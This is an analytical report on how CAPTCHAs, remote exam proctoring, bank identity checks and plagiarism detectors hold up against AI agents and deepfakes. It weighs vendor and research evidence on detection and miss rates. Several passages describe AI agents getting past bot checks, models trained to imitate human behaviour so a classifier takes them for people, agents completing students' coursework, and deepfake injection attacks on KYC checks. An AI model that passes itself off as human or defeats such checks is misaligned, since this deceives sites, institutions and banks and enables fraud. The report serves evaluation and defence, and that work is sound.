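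If an attacker can keep trying, a lower pass rate mainly makes getting through more expensive. An agent that passes 40% of the time needs 2.5 attempts per pass on average, and a better puzzle that cuts the rate to 20% raises that to five. hCaptcha's *Highly Effective Against Bots and Agents in 2026* argues that puzzles are worth using because they raise attackers' costs and reduce the volume of attacks. The company sells CAPTCHAs, but this limited argument is sound, and it holds even if some solvers aren't human.

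The cost of an attack depends on which model the attacker chooses. Liu and colleagues describe attacks on their new puzzles as "financially ruinous", citing a bill of $3,122 for GPT-5.2. In the same table, Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% of puzzles for a total of $6.50, or less than two dollars per success. That would deter someone who wants a million free email accounts, but probably not someone who wants 20 accounts for a fraud worth thousands. Limits on the number of attempts would hinder the second attacker more than the price does.

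### Scoring the visitor instead of the answer

In principle, background scoring avoids many of these problems because a correct answer is no longer enough to pass. Most of the evidence on how well it works comes from vendors. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared the company's own product with four others on 150 automated sessions each. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, and Roundtable's product had the highest.

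The two systems that relied mainly on device and network information did worst. This is plausible, since an agent in an ordinary browser on an ordinary computer has the same device information as a human user. Systems that also analysed behaviour did better, because many agents type and click in more regular patterns than people do.

The exact rates are hard to use. Only a third of the sessions came from AI agents, and the rest came from simple scripts and browser automation tools, so a system's overall rate may differ a lot from its rate against agents. Roundtable also did not measure how often the systems wrongly flagged humans, so a system that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%.

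The way a task is completed may still help distinguish people from AI agents, even when the answers no longer do. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared 97 people with 150 agent runs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CogCAPTCHA30, a set of 30 short tasks. Most of the tasks are classic psychology experiments on memory, perception or decision-making, but the set also includes image-grid CAPTCHAs.

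The agents did about as well as people on 13 of the 30 tasks. On those 13, a classifier given only the results could barely tell the groups apart, with an average score of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier given data on how the participants had worked scored 0.88. On the CAPTCHAs, for example, people and agents succeeded equally often but clicked on the squares in different patterns.

A score of 0.88 is good for research, but a classifier with that score would be hard to use on a website. If its ratings of people and agents follow bell curves of equal width, a site could catch about 80% of agents while wrongly flagging about 20% of people. If 100 of 10,000 visitors were agents, the site would flag about 80 agents and 1,980 people. Combining several tasks should improve accuracy, but each takes up to a minute, and visitors would have to complete them all.

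Song and colleagues also checked how agents solved eight of their puzzle types, accepting a correct answer only if the recorded actions fitted the intended method. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro became the top scorer at 45.0%. These agents had not been trained to pass the extra check, but a real attacker might train one to do so.

Rmus and colleagues tested what happens when someone trains a model against the signal. On three of the tasks, a classifier mistook ordinary frontier agents for humans in at most 20% of sessions. Models trained to match human behaviour on the task passed as human in 66% of sessions on average, and the largest model passed in 90.5%. When the same models faced a different task, the average fell back to 20%. This suggests that a site should keep changing its tasks, since a fixed set gives attackers something to train on.

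Three of the four researchers, including Rmus, work for the company Proof of Human and also wrote Roundtable's CAPTCHA test, so they have a commercial interest in behavioural signals. Their participants came from a single panel, and people who are older, tired or using assistive technology might well click in ways that the classifier was not trained on. *CogArena* (2026) is a separate benchmark of how closely agents reproduce human patterns in browser experiments.

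### What a solved puzzle tells a site operator

At the *CaptchaArena* pass rates of 94.1% for people and 69.2% for agents, solving a CAPTCHA is only weak evidence that a visitor is human. If 90% of visitors are people and 10% are agents, people make up about 92% of those who solve the puzzle.

The operator learns more from a failed puzzle. At the same rates, failure raises the chance that a visitor is an agent from 10% to 37%, but almost two-thirds of the visitors who fail are still people.

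Roundtable found that many agents refuse to attempt CAPTCHAs, although most could easily solve them when they tried. A CAPTCHA may therefore stop an agent that is openly running an errand for its owner but let through one that somebody has set up to get past it. This is the opposite of what a site needs if it is happy to serve the first agent and wants to keep out the second.

A solved puzzle shows that someone or something spent a little time or money to get in. That may be enough to protect a comment form from bulk spam, but it is not enough to enforce one vote per person or one bonus per new customer, because the solver could be an agent, a paid stranger, or the same person returning. A site with those limits needs evidence about who is behind the visit, for instance from signed agents or device attestation.

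## Remote exam proctoring

Proctoring software watches a candidate for a whole exam, which gives the institution far more evidence than a CAPTCHA that takes a few seconds. Its use grew during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Re-Examining the Examiners* (Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 poll in which 77% of institutions used remote proctoring or planned to.

### From the identity check to the decision

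A remote exam usually begins with the candidate holding an identity document up to the webcam and then turning the camera around the room. This catches impostors, notes on the wall and other people in the room. It happens before the exam starts, so it can't show who or what supplies the answers during the exam.

A locked browser takes over the screen and prevents the candidate from opening other pages or programs. It works against people who want to look something up, but it controls only the computer it runs on and cannot detect other devices in the room.

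The webcam and microphone partly cover that gap. They detect a candidate who glances aside, talks, leaves the chair or has someone else in the room. They miss anything outside the picture, and they can't show where an answer came from. A candidate reading a chatbot's answer on the exam screen looks much like one reading the question.

Few institutions could pay people to watch every recording in full, so software flags unusual gaze, movement or typing. Some honest candidates constantly differ from what the software treats as normal. Hutchinson and colleagues describe a study of 357 students in which proctoring software flagged Black students and students with darker skin significantly more often than lighter-skinned classmates. Disabled students have faced unfair accusations because of how they move, or because a care attendant appeared in the recording. Help from AI triggers a flag only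 if it changes how the candidate looks, sounds or types.

A human reviewer then looks at the flagged sessions and dismisses the false alarms. If reviewers see only those sessions, the detection rate of the whole process is

detection rate of the flags × share of flagged violations that reviewers uphold

If the software flags half of all violations and reviewers uphold 80% of those, the university catches 40%. Review can greatly reduce the number of honest students accused, but it can't catch a violation that the software missed. A live proctor watching the exam might notice such a violation.

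Finally, the institution decides whether to release the result. The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT law school admission test, can put a "score hold" on a result while it investigates. Krinsky, an LSAC executive, reports in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* that remote candidates were about 40% of test takers but accounted for most of the score holds. A remote candidate was therefore at least 1.5 times as likely as one in a test centre to have a score held. Krinsky does not say how many holds ended in a finding of misconduct. The difference could mean that people cheat more at home, or that remote sessions produce more grounds for suspicion.

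### Three ways to get help from AI

A candidate can consult AI on a second device, use an AI tool on the same computer as the exam, or hand the whole quiz to an AI agent that signs in, reads the questions and submits the answers.

The University of Missouri System's *AI testing threats and countermeasures* rates several exam arrangements against each kind of help. "Defeats" means the arrangement should prevent the help completely. "Makes difficult" covers a wide range, but the arrangement should at least reduce the help significantly. "Vulnerable" means the help is likely to go undetected in many cases.

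| Arrangement | Second device | AI tool on the exam computer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, ordinary browser, no proctor | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Online, locked browser, no proctor | Vulnerable | Defeats | Defeats |
| Online, proctoring service with browser controls | Makes difficult | Defeats | Defeats |
| In person, locked browser | Makes difficult | Defeats | Defeats |
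| In person, on paper | Makes difficult | Defeats | Defeats |

By these ratings, only the locked browser protects against agents, because an agent has to operate the exam computer. Watching the candidate adds protection only against second devices, and even a paper exam doesn't get the top rating against those.

The table helps show which control addresses which problem, but it reflects the university's judgement, and the page reports no test to support it. All its examples of agents are AI browsers, so the top rating may not apply to other kinds of agents.

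### Agents in learning platforms

Much ordinary teaching fits the first row of the table. Many courses run on a learning platform such as Canvas, where students read the materials, take quizzes, join discussions and hand in work, usually without a proctor.

In November 2025, California Virtual Campus, which coordinates online courses for the state's community colleges, published a white paper titled *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI*. It relays reports from teaching staff that agents can log in to Canvas with a student's credentials, find the assignments and complete them, including quizzes and discussions. The work looks mostly like a human's, and the agents' web traffic resembles an ordinary browser's. Colleges told the organisation that neither Canvas's tools nor their own detection systems could identify or block this activity.

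These reports describe what agents can do but don't estimate how many students use them. Several teachers have also demonstrated these abilities in public. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes a demonstration by David Wiley in which OpenAI's agent logged in to Canvas, checked the to-do list, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment.

The Modern Language Association (MLA), a professional body for teachers of language and literature, had issued a statement the month before. Academic Freedom on the Line's *AI is an Academic Freedom Issue* quotes its main demand, that lawmakers, platform vendors and makers of AI browsers cooperate so that institutions have the "ability and option to block agentic AI when needed". The statement adds that institutions may lack the technical capacity to do this alone. In the MLA's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2025), Anna Mills,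 who helped draft it, says agents seem worse to her than chatbots because an agent can finish an assignment without the student knowing what it was about, whereas a student who copies a question into a chatbot has at least handled the question.

California Virtual Campus has asked Instructure, the company behind Canvas, to build tools that detect and block agents. The colleges' central office is also piloting network restrictions, locked browsers and stricter sign-in rules that require a second proof of identity. The sign-in rules look like the weakest of these measures against agents, because they are designed to keep strangers out of an account and here the account's owner has given the agent access.

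Blackboard, another platform vendor, doubts that blocking alone would help. Its *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* argues that a lasting solution requires the makers of AI agents to give platforms a reliable way to identify those agents. This would work only for agents whose makers agree, though those are probably the ones most students use.

### Evidence that proctoring works

Supervision seems to discourage students from using AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares how quickly students answered maths word problems, which suit a chatbot, and graph-based questions, which are more awkward for one, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In unproctored assessments, students sped up on the word problems relative to the graph questions by about 1.1% a quarter, or 11.6% in total. Proctored assessments showed no measurable change. If students had become less patient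 with word problems, they should have sped up in proctored assessments too.

The study supports proctoring as a deterrent but doesn't give a detection rate. It reports averages, which a small group of determined cheats would hardly affect. If one student in 50 used AI under proctoring and halved their response time, the average would fall by only one or two per cent. A cheat who took care not to answer too quickly would not affect it at all.

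Exam scores are harder to interpret. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) reviews a 2020 study of 648 students in two online courses, where average scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower under webcam proctoring than in earlier terms without it. Reduced cheating may explain some of that gap, but so may stress or other differences between the terms. Hutchinson and colleagues also cite a study that found no significant difference between proctored and unproctored scores.

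Another study in the same review suggests less cheating. Across 18 courses and about 2,000 students, scores on unproctored online exams correlated at 0.59 with the same students' scores on proctored in-person exams. The study concluded that cheating was either uncommon or not much use. But a correlation measures whether students keep roughly the same order, so it would have been the same if everyone had gained ten points by cheating. The data also predate public access to modern AI assistants, which are much more useful in an exam than a quick web search.

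Some researchers try to detect cheating from the exam software's records. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025) reports that most work on detecting cheats in online exams concentrates on physical behaviour, and that very few studies look for AI use in how candidates handle the exam. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) describes one such study, which grouped students in a proctored exam by actions such as selecting text or leaving the exam window. About a third of them showed patterns that could fit AI-assisted cheating.

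That third is not a cheating rate, because grouping students by similar behaviour doesn't show why they behaved that way, and people select text for innocent reasons. Such records also cover only the exam computer, so a student using a second device could appear honest.

### Why ACCA and the LSAT returned to test centres

Two large testing bodies gave up most of their remote exams in 2026. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students, has held its scheduled exams in centres since March, except in countries without centres.

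Press coverage presented this as a response to AI, but ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* never mention AI. They refer to concerns about security "as technology evolves" and give no figures for cheating. The link to AI comes from ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, who spoke to the Financial Times. City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* quotes her as saying that the sophistication of cheating systems was "outpacing" the available safeguards. *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), a note by the law firm Kingsley Napley, reports that ACCA thought AI tools had brought the problem to a "tipping point".

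The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams* includes only one case. A student reported that a friend had put exam questions to a chatbot, apparently using a second device, which a locked browser cannot control.

In August 2025, LSAC announced that it would suspend online LSAT testing in mainland China after that October's exam. Krinsky, in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, blamed organised efforts by individuals and companies that claimed to sell cheating services for virtually every standardised test. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025), summarising a Reuters investigation, put their prices at $8,000 or more for a nearly perfect score.

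A wider change came a year later, in August 2026, when LSAC began requiring almost all candidates worldwide to take the LSAT in a test centre. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* links the change to the scandal in its headline, which is a reasonable inference. LSAC's February announcement gives test security as the main reason, along with fewer technical problems and score holds, but doesn't mention cheating services or AI.

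The services that worried LSAC in 2025 mostly sold human help. In a passage quoted in Ms. JD's *No Room for Flexibility*, Steve Addicott of Caveon, a test-security firm, says such groups sometimes gain remote access to a candidate's computer and answer the questions themselves. This is much harder when a test centre supplies the computer. Using a test centre does less to prevent question theft, since the Reuters investigation found that the groups also used hidden cameras to photograph exams there. Krinsky therefore calls the return to centres "not a panacea".

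### The case for keeping remote exams

In August 2026 the British think tank Policy Exchange called on universities to end unsupervised remote exams immediately. The think tank's evidence, described in Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026), came from freedom of information requests to 120 universities in 2024. Of these, 78% used remote online exams that counted towards a degree, but only 10% used online proctoring for all of them. About a third of the universities' policies for these exams did not mention generative AI, and 70% of universities planned to keep using unsupervised online exams.

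Policy Exchange's argument is strong when applied to unsupervised exams, where honest students lose out to classmates who break a rule the university can't enforce. The e-Assessment Association's *AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment* accepts that telling students not to use AI isn't credible in those conditions, although it opposes a simple return to the exam hall. The 2024 figures provide much less evidence about proctored remote exams.

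Others object to exam halls because of what they test. When England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, warned that some assessments were "not fit for purpose", Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, replied that returning to in-person exams would be the worst possible response. *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) summarises Coate's view that such exams are a poor test of students' skills. That may be true, but even a well-designed assignment is not reliable evidence of a student's skills if an agent can complete it alone.

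The access argument seems harder to answer. California Virtual Campus warns that a return to in-person or handwritten exams would be hardest on working adults, disabled students and people who depend on online courses. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, ACCA students said there was one exam centre in Northern Ireland and none in Devon or Cornwall, and one student faced a 280-mile round trip. Remote exams have also become more popular. Hutchinson and colleagues surveyed 127 people who had taken a proctored exam, and 53% preferred online exams to traditional ones, mainly for convenience.

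LSAC has tried to address the access argument by allowing exceptions. Krinsky explains in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* that candidates may apply to test remotely if they have a medical need that a centre can't accommodate, or if they live more than 180 miles or three hours' travel from one. A live human proctor watches everyone who tests remotely. Live proctoring is easier to arrange for a small group than for the 39% of candidates (about 10,400 people) who tested remotely in August 2025. ACCA similarly argues that fewer remote exams will be easier to protect. It offers disabled candidates extra support inside its centres, according to its FAQs, though Kingsley Napley describes medical needs as possible grounds for a remote exam.

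Dishonest candidates also have a reason to seek exceptions. LSAC asks for documents, and ACCA cancels the result of anyone who sits a remote exam in a country other than the one they booked.

Vendors, who are not neutral judges, argue that better security would make most of these restrictions unnecessary. Writing for the testing company PSI, Dalrymple (2026) says in *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure* that several layers of security can give candidates more choice without loss of trust. The exam-services company VICTVS, in *ACCA and the End of Remote Exams* (2026), questions whether remote exams are as risky as people think.

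Independent support for vendors' claims is uneven. Missouri's ratings favour locked browsers against agents, but they are not test results. The maths study shows that students behave differently under proctoring, but it does not separate the effects of the browser, the camera and the fear of getting caught. Several participants in Hutchinson and colleagues' study said they could get around the software. An institution could learn more by running known violations through its own system, much as Caveon does with undercover candidates.

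New devices are a problem in exam halls too. *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating using wearable tech* (Tes, 2026) reports that Ofqual, England's exams regulator, has told exam boards to train invigilators to deal with wearable technology before the summer 2027 exams.

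## Identity checks by document, face and video interview

When someone opens a bank account from a phone, the bank runs a longer version of the identity check used at the start of a remote exam. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards behind the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that banks follow. According to FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes*, the standards call for banks to identify customers using reliable, independent sources.

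A deepfake is an AI-generated image, video or voice that convincingly imitates a real person. Deepfakes make impostors harder to catch because an impostor can use one to show the face of the person they claim to be.

### What each step takes as proof

The applicant first photographs a passport, identity card or driving licence. Software checks the image for signs of forgery and reads the name. At best, a pass shows that the document is genuine and that the applicant has it or a picture of it, but not that the applicant is the person named on it. Older kinds of forgery are still common at this step. *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025), by Entrust, a company that sells identity verification, attributes 47% of document fraud to physical counterfeits and 35% to digital forgeries.

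Next, the applicant takes a selfie, and software compares it with the photograph on the document. The bank treats a match as proof that the applicant owns the document, even though the applicant supplied both pictures. In the South China Morning Post, Francis Fong of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation points out that banks there have no identity data of their own covering the whole population, so a fake card can pass if its details agree with each other. A photographed document is therefore a weak form of the independent source described by FATF. A government database or the photograph stored on a passport's chip would be better.

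Some liveness checks require a movement the applicant can't predict, while others analyse the image without requiring any action. Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a blog post by a security-training company, distinguishes three things a bank has to confirm: that the applicant is the right person, is real, and is present at that moment. A selfie match confirms only that the applicant is the right person.

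In some countries, including Germany, a bank can also have an employee interview the applicant by live video. The employee looks at the face and the document, asks questions, and takes natural answers as proof of the applicant's identity. Unlike fixed software, an interviewer can follow up on something odd, but they rely on the same camera signal as the earlier steps.

How much protection the steps give together depends on whether the same impostors pass each one. If three checks each missed 20% of impostors, and their misses were independent, only 0.8% would pass all three. But one good fake face may pass the selfie match and the liveness check and also fool the interviewer. In the worst case, the same 20% pass every time, and the second and third checks add no protection.

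### Two categories of attack

Specialists divide attacks on face checks into two categories. In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera something false. BetaNews' *Deepfake fraud attempts grow over 2,000 percent* gives masks, make-up and a second screen as examples. In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the camera's signal to the bank's system with false images.

Defences against presentation attacks look for traces of a false object, such as the edge of a mask or the flat surface of a screen. An injected video may not contain these traces, because no false object was placed in front of a camera. A system that catches every mask in a laboratory could therefore still have no protection against injection. To catch an injected video, the system has to establish where the signal came from or find signs that the images are synthetic.

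The standards follow the same division. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, covers only attacks on the camera itself. The tester makes several types of fake, presents each type many times, and calculates for each

attack presentation classification error rate = fakes accepted as genuine ÷ fakes presented

This is the miss rate for that type of attack. Under the standard, the tester also reports the false-flag rate, which is how often the system rejects genuine people. A bank can't get either figure from its own daily numbers.

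Testers report the miss rate for each type of fake separately because a low average can be misleading. If a system catches nine types every time and never catches the tenth, its average miss rate is only 10%, but a fraudster who finds the tenth type will get through every time.

If a laboratory presents 100 fakes of one type and the system catches them all, the true miss rate for that type could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result also doesn't cover types of fake that the laboratory didn't make. ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, so "tested to the standard" means little unless the vendor gives the error rates.

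A newer European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, sets out how to evaluate a system's ability to detect injection. Biometric Update, a trade publication, lists it alongside ISO/IEC 25456, an emerging international standard. A vendor that quotes only an ISO/IEC 30107-3 result, even a good one, has therefore given no evidence that its system detects injection.

NIST SP 800-63-4, the 2025 revision of the US government's digital identity guidelines, covers what an identity service should do, while the other two documents cover how to test one. According to Brightside, the revision makes detecting injection attacks a control objective at the higher assurance levels. The guidelines are for federal agencies and don't bind private banks, though a bank could write the same requirement into its contracts.

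### What the public studies established

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) is the most detailed public survey of tools for fooling identity checks. It covers 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera-injection tools that people discussed on criminal forums and social media between July 2024 and April 2025.

Only five of the 17 face-swapping tools could work in real time, and only three of those offered a way to use them in a live identity check. Six of the 17 reproduced facial movement well. Most of the tools were products for entertainment or creative work, with no stated connection to fraud.

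These findings come entirely from the documentation and websites of the 17 tools, which the researchers did not test. This could bias the count in either direction, because someone selling to criminals has a reason to exaggerate, while a company making a social media toy has no reason to mention identity checks.

The evidence on the eight injection tools is a little better because it includes some testing, though the study reports only aggregate results. Most of these tools seemed unable to reliably defeat modern systems that make unpredictable requests and check their own software for tampering. The researchers did not fully validate the tools against every commercial KYC product, and they describe their sample as a small part of what is available.

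The study's summary says that some face-swapping tools already deliver impersonation "capable of undermining digital KYC", but documentation alone can't establish this. The study shows that such tools exist and what their makers promise. It gives no success rate against any bank. It is also ageing, since the newest tool in the sample dates from April 2025 at the latest and the researchers expected face swaps to become more realistic within 12 to 15 months.

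FATF's horizon scan, which Shufti's *5 Key Takeaways from the FATF Horizon Scan Report on Deepfakes* dates to 22 December 2025, draws on a June 2025 meeting at which law enforcement agencies described their own cases. In one jurisdiction, criminals got past facial recognition and opened bank accounts with identities that combined victims' and suspects' details. In another, fraudsters used deepfakes to register the cryptocurrency wallets that received their proceeds.

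Deepfakes have passed real checks, and the evidence comes from police as well as from companies with products to sell. FATF doesn't say how often this happens. Its list of warning signs is useful partly because many of them don't involve faces. A bank can look for one device that serves several customers, or for new accounts where money leaves as soon as it arrives. Those signs can expose an account even after its owner has passed the face check.

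At a security conference in 2026, TD Bank's Eric Huber said that tools for defeating banks' identity checks were cheap, widely available and in use, according to American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026). Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks* reports that MIT Technology Review examined 22 public channels and groups advertising such services. The sellers name well-known banks as targets. Although the advertisements are good evidence of demand, they do little to show that the services work.

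### Cases that give a miss rate

Criminal investigations occasionally reveal both how many false applications banks refused and how many they accepted.

In the clearest example, Hong Kong police arrested eight people in April 2025 over a scheme that used at least 21 identity cards reported lost by their owners. In a news report carried by the AI Incident Database, police say the group used deepfake images in 44 applications for bank accounts and that 30 succeeded, a miss rate of 68%.

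That figure can't be applied to banks in general, because it comes from one group, which police knew about only because it had done enough damage to attract an investigation. Groups whose applications all failed might have given up without being counted, which would make the figure too high. It could also be too low, since the most successful groups may not have been caught, and some of the 14 refusals may have had nothing to do with the face. Still, 30 successes are unlikely to be luck alone.

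An earlier Hong Kong case suggests that other checks on a loan application can stop fraud that a face check misses. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program* describes a group that opened 54 bank accounts with stolen identity cards and made up to 90 loan applications, of which lenders granted four. Lenders normally look at income and credit history as well as identity, which may be why they granted so few.

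In the Netherlands, one man opened 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. The bank checked applicants by comparing a photographed identity document with a selfie. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that some of the documents came from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat. The fraud was discovered because one application combined a woman's document with a selfie of a man. Brightside says software had accepted the pair and a human reviewer noticed the mismatch.

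*2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan* (van Dijke, 2026) reported in June that a deepfake fraudster who opened almost 50 bank accounts had received two and a half years in prison. He told the court that he knew nothing about the deepfakes. Nobody has published how many of his applications the bank turned down, so we can't calculate a miss rate from the case. The bank found out through one absurd mistake, which led to the discovery of dozens of accounts that had passed its checks.

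### What the industry's figures count

Far larger numbers come from companies that sell protection against deepfakes. The best known is in *Weaponized AI* (2026), a white paper from the cybersecurity company Group-IB. It reports 8,065 attempts between January and August 2025 to pass one financial institution's identity check for loans using deepfake photographs. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* describes the attempts as injection attacks.

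Group-IB's dates are not quite consistent. It places 1,618 of the attempts in the last four months of 2024 and the other 80% later, so the total must cover twelve months, with 6,447 attempts in the eight months of 2025. But the 88 devices it linked to the fraud match its monthly chart for January to August alone. Either way, each device made dozens of attempts, so a fairly small number of people could have been responsible for all of them.

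Group-IB introduced new detection rules at the end of November 2024. The number of new devices in its chart fell from 64 that month to two in December, and the company attributes the drop to its defences. The defences may have caused it, but the chart includes only devices that Group-IB's system recognised, so fraudsters who switched to something it did not recognise would also have disappeared from the chart. If the twelve-month reading is correct, the attempts Group-IB caught rose from about 400 a month in late 2024 to about 800 a month in 2025. Better detection or more fraud could explain that rise.

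These figures can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because the 8,065 attempts include only those that somebody caught. The white paper also counts 5,702 fraudulent accounts among its detections, but doesn't report how many were already open, or had received a loan, before anyone noticed the fraud.

Growth rates are also based only on detected attacks. Entrust reports that injection attacks rose by 40% in a year. A company would report the same rise if it caught 50 attacks last year and 70 this year. If it faced 100 attacks each year, attacks didn't increase and its detection improved. If it faced 100 last year and 200 this year, attacks doubled and its detection rate fell from 50% to 35%.

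The companies also disagree with each other. The World Economic Forum quotes growth figures from two more vendors, iProov and Jumio, and iProov's *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) adds a later figure for Apple's mobile devices. BetaNews reports a figure from Signicat, an identity company that surveyed 1,200 people in finance and payments.

| Company | What it counted | Reported growth |
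|---|---|---|
| Entrust | Injection attacks | 40% in a year |
| Entrust | Deepfaked selfies | 58% in 2025 |
| Jumio | Injection attacks | 88% in a year |
| iProov | Injection attacks | 783% in 2024 |
| iProov | Injection attacks on Apple mobile devices | 741% in 2025 |
| Signicat | Deepfake fraud attempts | 2,137% in three years |

Every figure shows an increase, and this kind of fraud is very likely growing. But the figures range from 40% to 783% for roughly the same thing, which suggests that they reflect each company's customers and detectors as much as the fraud itself. Very large percentage increases also tend to start from very small numbers. Entrust warns that its data may not represent the wider market.

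Fortune (2025) quotes Ant International, a payment company, as finding that more than 70% of new enrolments in some markets "may be deepfake attempts". This figure also needs care because it covers suspected cases in markets that the company selected. A bank elsewhere can't use it to predict its own share of deepfake attempts.

### Whether a human interviewer would notice

The Dutch reviewer caught a man's selfie next to a woman's document after software had let the mismatch through. The case seems to support putting a person in the process, but only weakly, because this is about the easiest mismatch a reviewer could get. FATF also stresses that human experts can spot anomalies that automated systems miss.

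A 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, as summarised by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, found that listeners correctly identified an AI-generated voice only about 60% of the time. They judged a cloned voice and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time.

The 60% is a detection rate, which is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate. The 80% is more worrying for a bank that compares callers with a recording. In an account-opening interview, the employee has usually never heard the applicant before, so has nothing to compare the voice with.

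According to ASIS International, people could once spot fake video because the mouth and the sound didn't match, but newer tools have fixed this. A fraud case described by Group-IB suggests how persuasive a live call can be. A finance worker in Hong Kong doubted a message about a secret payment, but transferred $25 million after joining a video conference with deepfakes who looked and sounded like colleagues. Unlike a bank's interviewer, the worker was not trained to check identities, but had the advantage of already knowing the people being impersonated.

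Doing well in a technical job interview is weak evidence that a candidate is who they claim to be. Group-IB describes an espionage campaign, linked to North Korea, in which more than 300 US companies hired remote IT workers under stolen or invented identities. Interviewers for technical jobs mostly want to know whether a candidate can do the work, and these candidates may well have been able to.

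### People with AI tools, and agents

Nearly all the documented cases involve people who used AI tools for one part of a fraud. The Dutch man is typical. According to Brightside, he asked a chatbot how banks verify identity, used separate face-swapping software for the pictures, and deposited cash in person. The Hong Kong groups also had members, recruits and a division of labour.

To run the whole process, an AI agent would have to obtain an identity, fill in the application, pass the face check and then use the account, without a person directing each step. There is little public evidence that this has happened. FATF lists fully automated money laundering by agents among its "potential risks". It also describes a scheme in which agents recruit and manage people who lend out their accounts, and deepfakes get past any identity checks. FATF says several of its scenarios come from real cases,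 but doesn't say whether this is one of them.

Current agents can easily fill in the forms, since they already do far longer office tasks. Passing the face check requires a separate tool, and an agent's general competence doesn't help much with it. An agent could, however, handle more applications than people do by hand. The Hong Kong group made 44 applications and the Dutch man opened 46 accounts, numbers that a few people can manage without one.

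*US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, October 2026) reports on agents inside accounts that customers had already opened. Some of those customers may have asked an assistant to help with their money. A know-your-customer check can't detect this, because the real customer passed it honestly, perhaps years earlier.

Criminals exploit the same gap. In Entrust's data, 82% of fraud attempts against payment companies targeted existing customers' logins, compared with 55% at digital-first banks. Other criminals persuade real people to open accounts in their own names and hand them over. The document is then genuine, the face matches and the person is present, so even a liveness check that caught every fake would let them through.

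## Plagiarism checks and AI-text detectors

A student who hands in a chatbot's essay has usually logged in under their own name, so an identity check finds nothing wrong. The university has to judge the essay itself, usually starting with a plagiarism check. The plagiarism checker Turnitin serves more than 71 million students, and 98% of UK universities use it, according to figures quoted by Carrillo (2026) in *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash*.

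### Text matching step by step

A plagiarism checker looks for strings of words that also appear in other texts. *FindMyText* (2026) describes a research system that works in a standard way. The system splits a text into overlapping sequences of k words, so a text of n words produces n − k + 1 sequences. It converts each sequence into a number, called a hash, and identical sequences always get the same hash. It looks up each hash in an index that lists the documents containing that sequence.

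Take sequences of three words, and suppose the index includes a source with this sentence:

*The river floods every spring because the snow melts quickly.*

A student writes:

*The river floods every spring because warm weather melts the snow.*

The student's sentence has 11 words and therefore nine three-word sequences. Four of them are in the source: "the river floods", "river floods every", "floods every spring" and "every spring because". Together they cover the first six words. According to National Chengchi University's *Turnitin Instructor Guide*, Turnitin's score is the number of matching words divided by the total, so the sentence would score 6/11, or 55%. The last three words don't count because the source has them in a different order.

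Now suppose a chatbot writes a new sentence on the same subject:

*Each year, melting snow makes the river burst its banks.*

None of its eight sequences is in the source, so it scores 0%, although it makes the same point.

Real systems compare sequences longer than three words, because many three-word phrases turn up everywhere by chance. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014) used seven-word sequences to search for copying among papers on the preprint server arXiv. Its system saved space by storing only some of the hashes. It slid a window along the text and kept the smallest hash in each group of w neighbours. If each sequence has k words, two texts that share a passage of at least k + w − 1 words are certain to have a stored hash in common. With w = 6, that meant 12 words, and the index shrank by a factor of about 3.6.

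The program can't distinguish plagiarism from innocent matches. It highlights quotations, bibliographies and common phrases, so Turnitin says a human must always review the report.

### Why generated text looks original

Text matching relies on people copying to save effort. A language model composes text from patterns it learned in training, so it doesn't need to copy, and it rarely reproduces a long passage word for word.

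Several studies have put AI-written papers through iThenticate, a text-matching service for journals. In *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, an early test from 2023, generated abstracts had a median similarity score of 27%. The real abstracts scored 100% because they had already been published. A free checker gave the generated abstracts a median of 0%.

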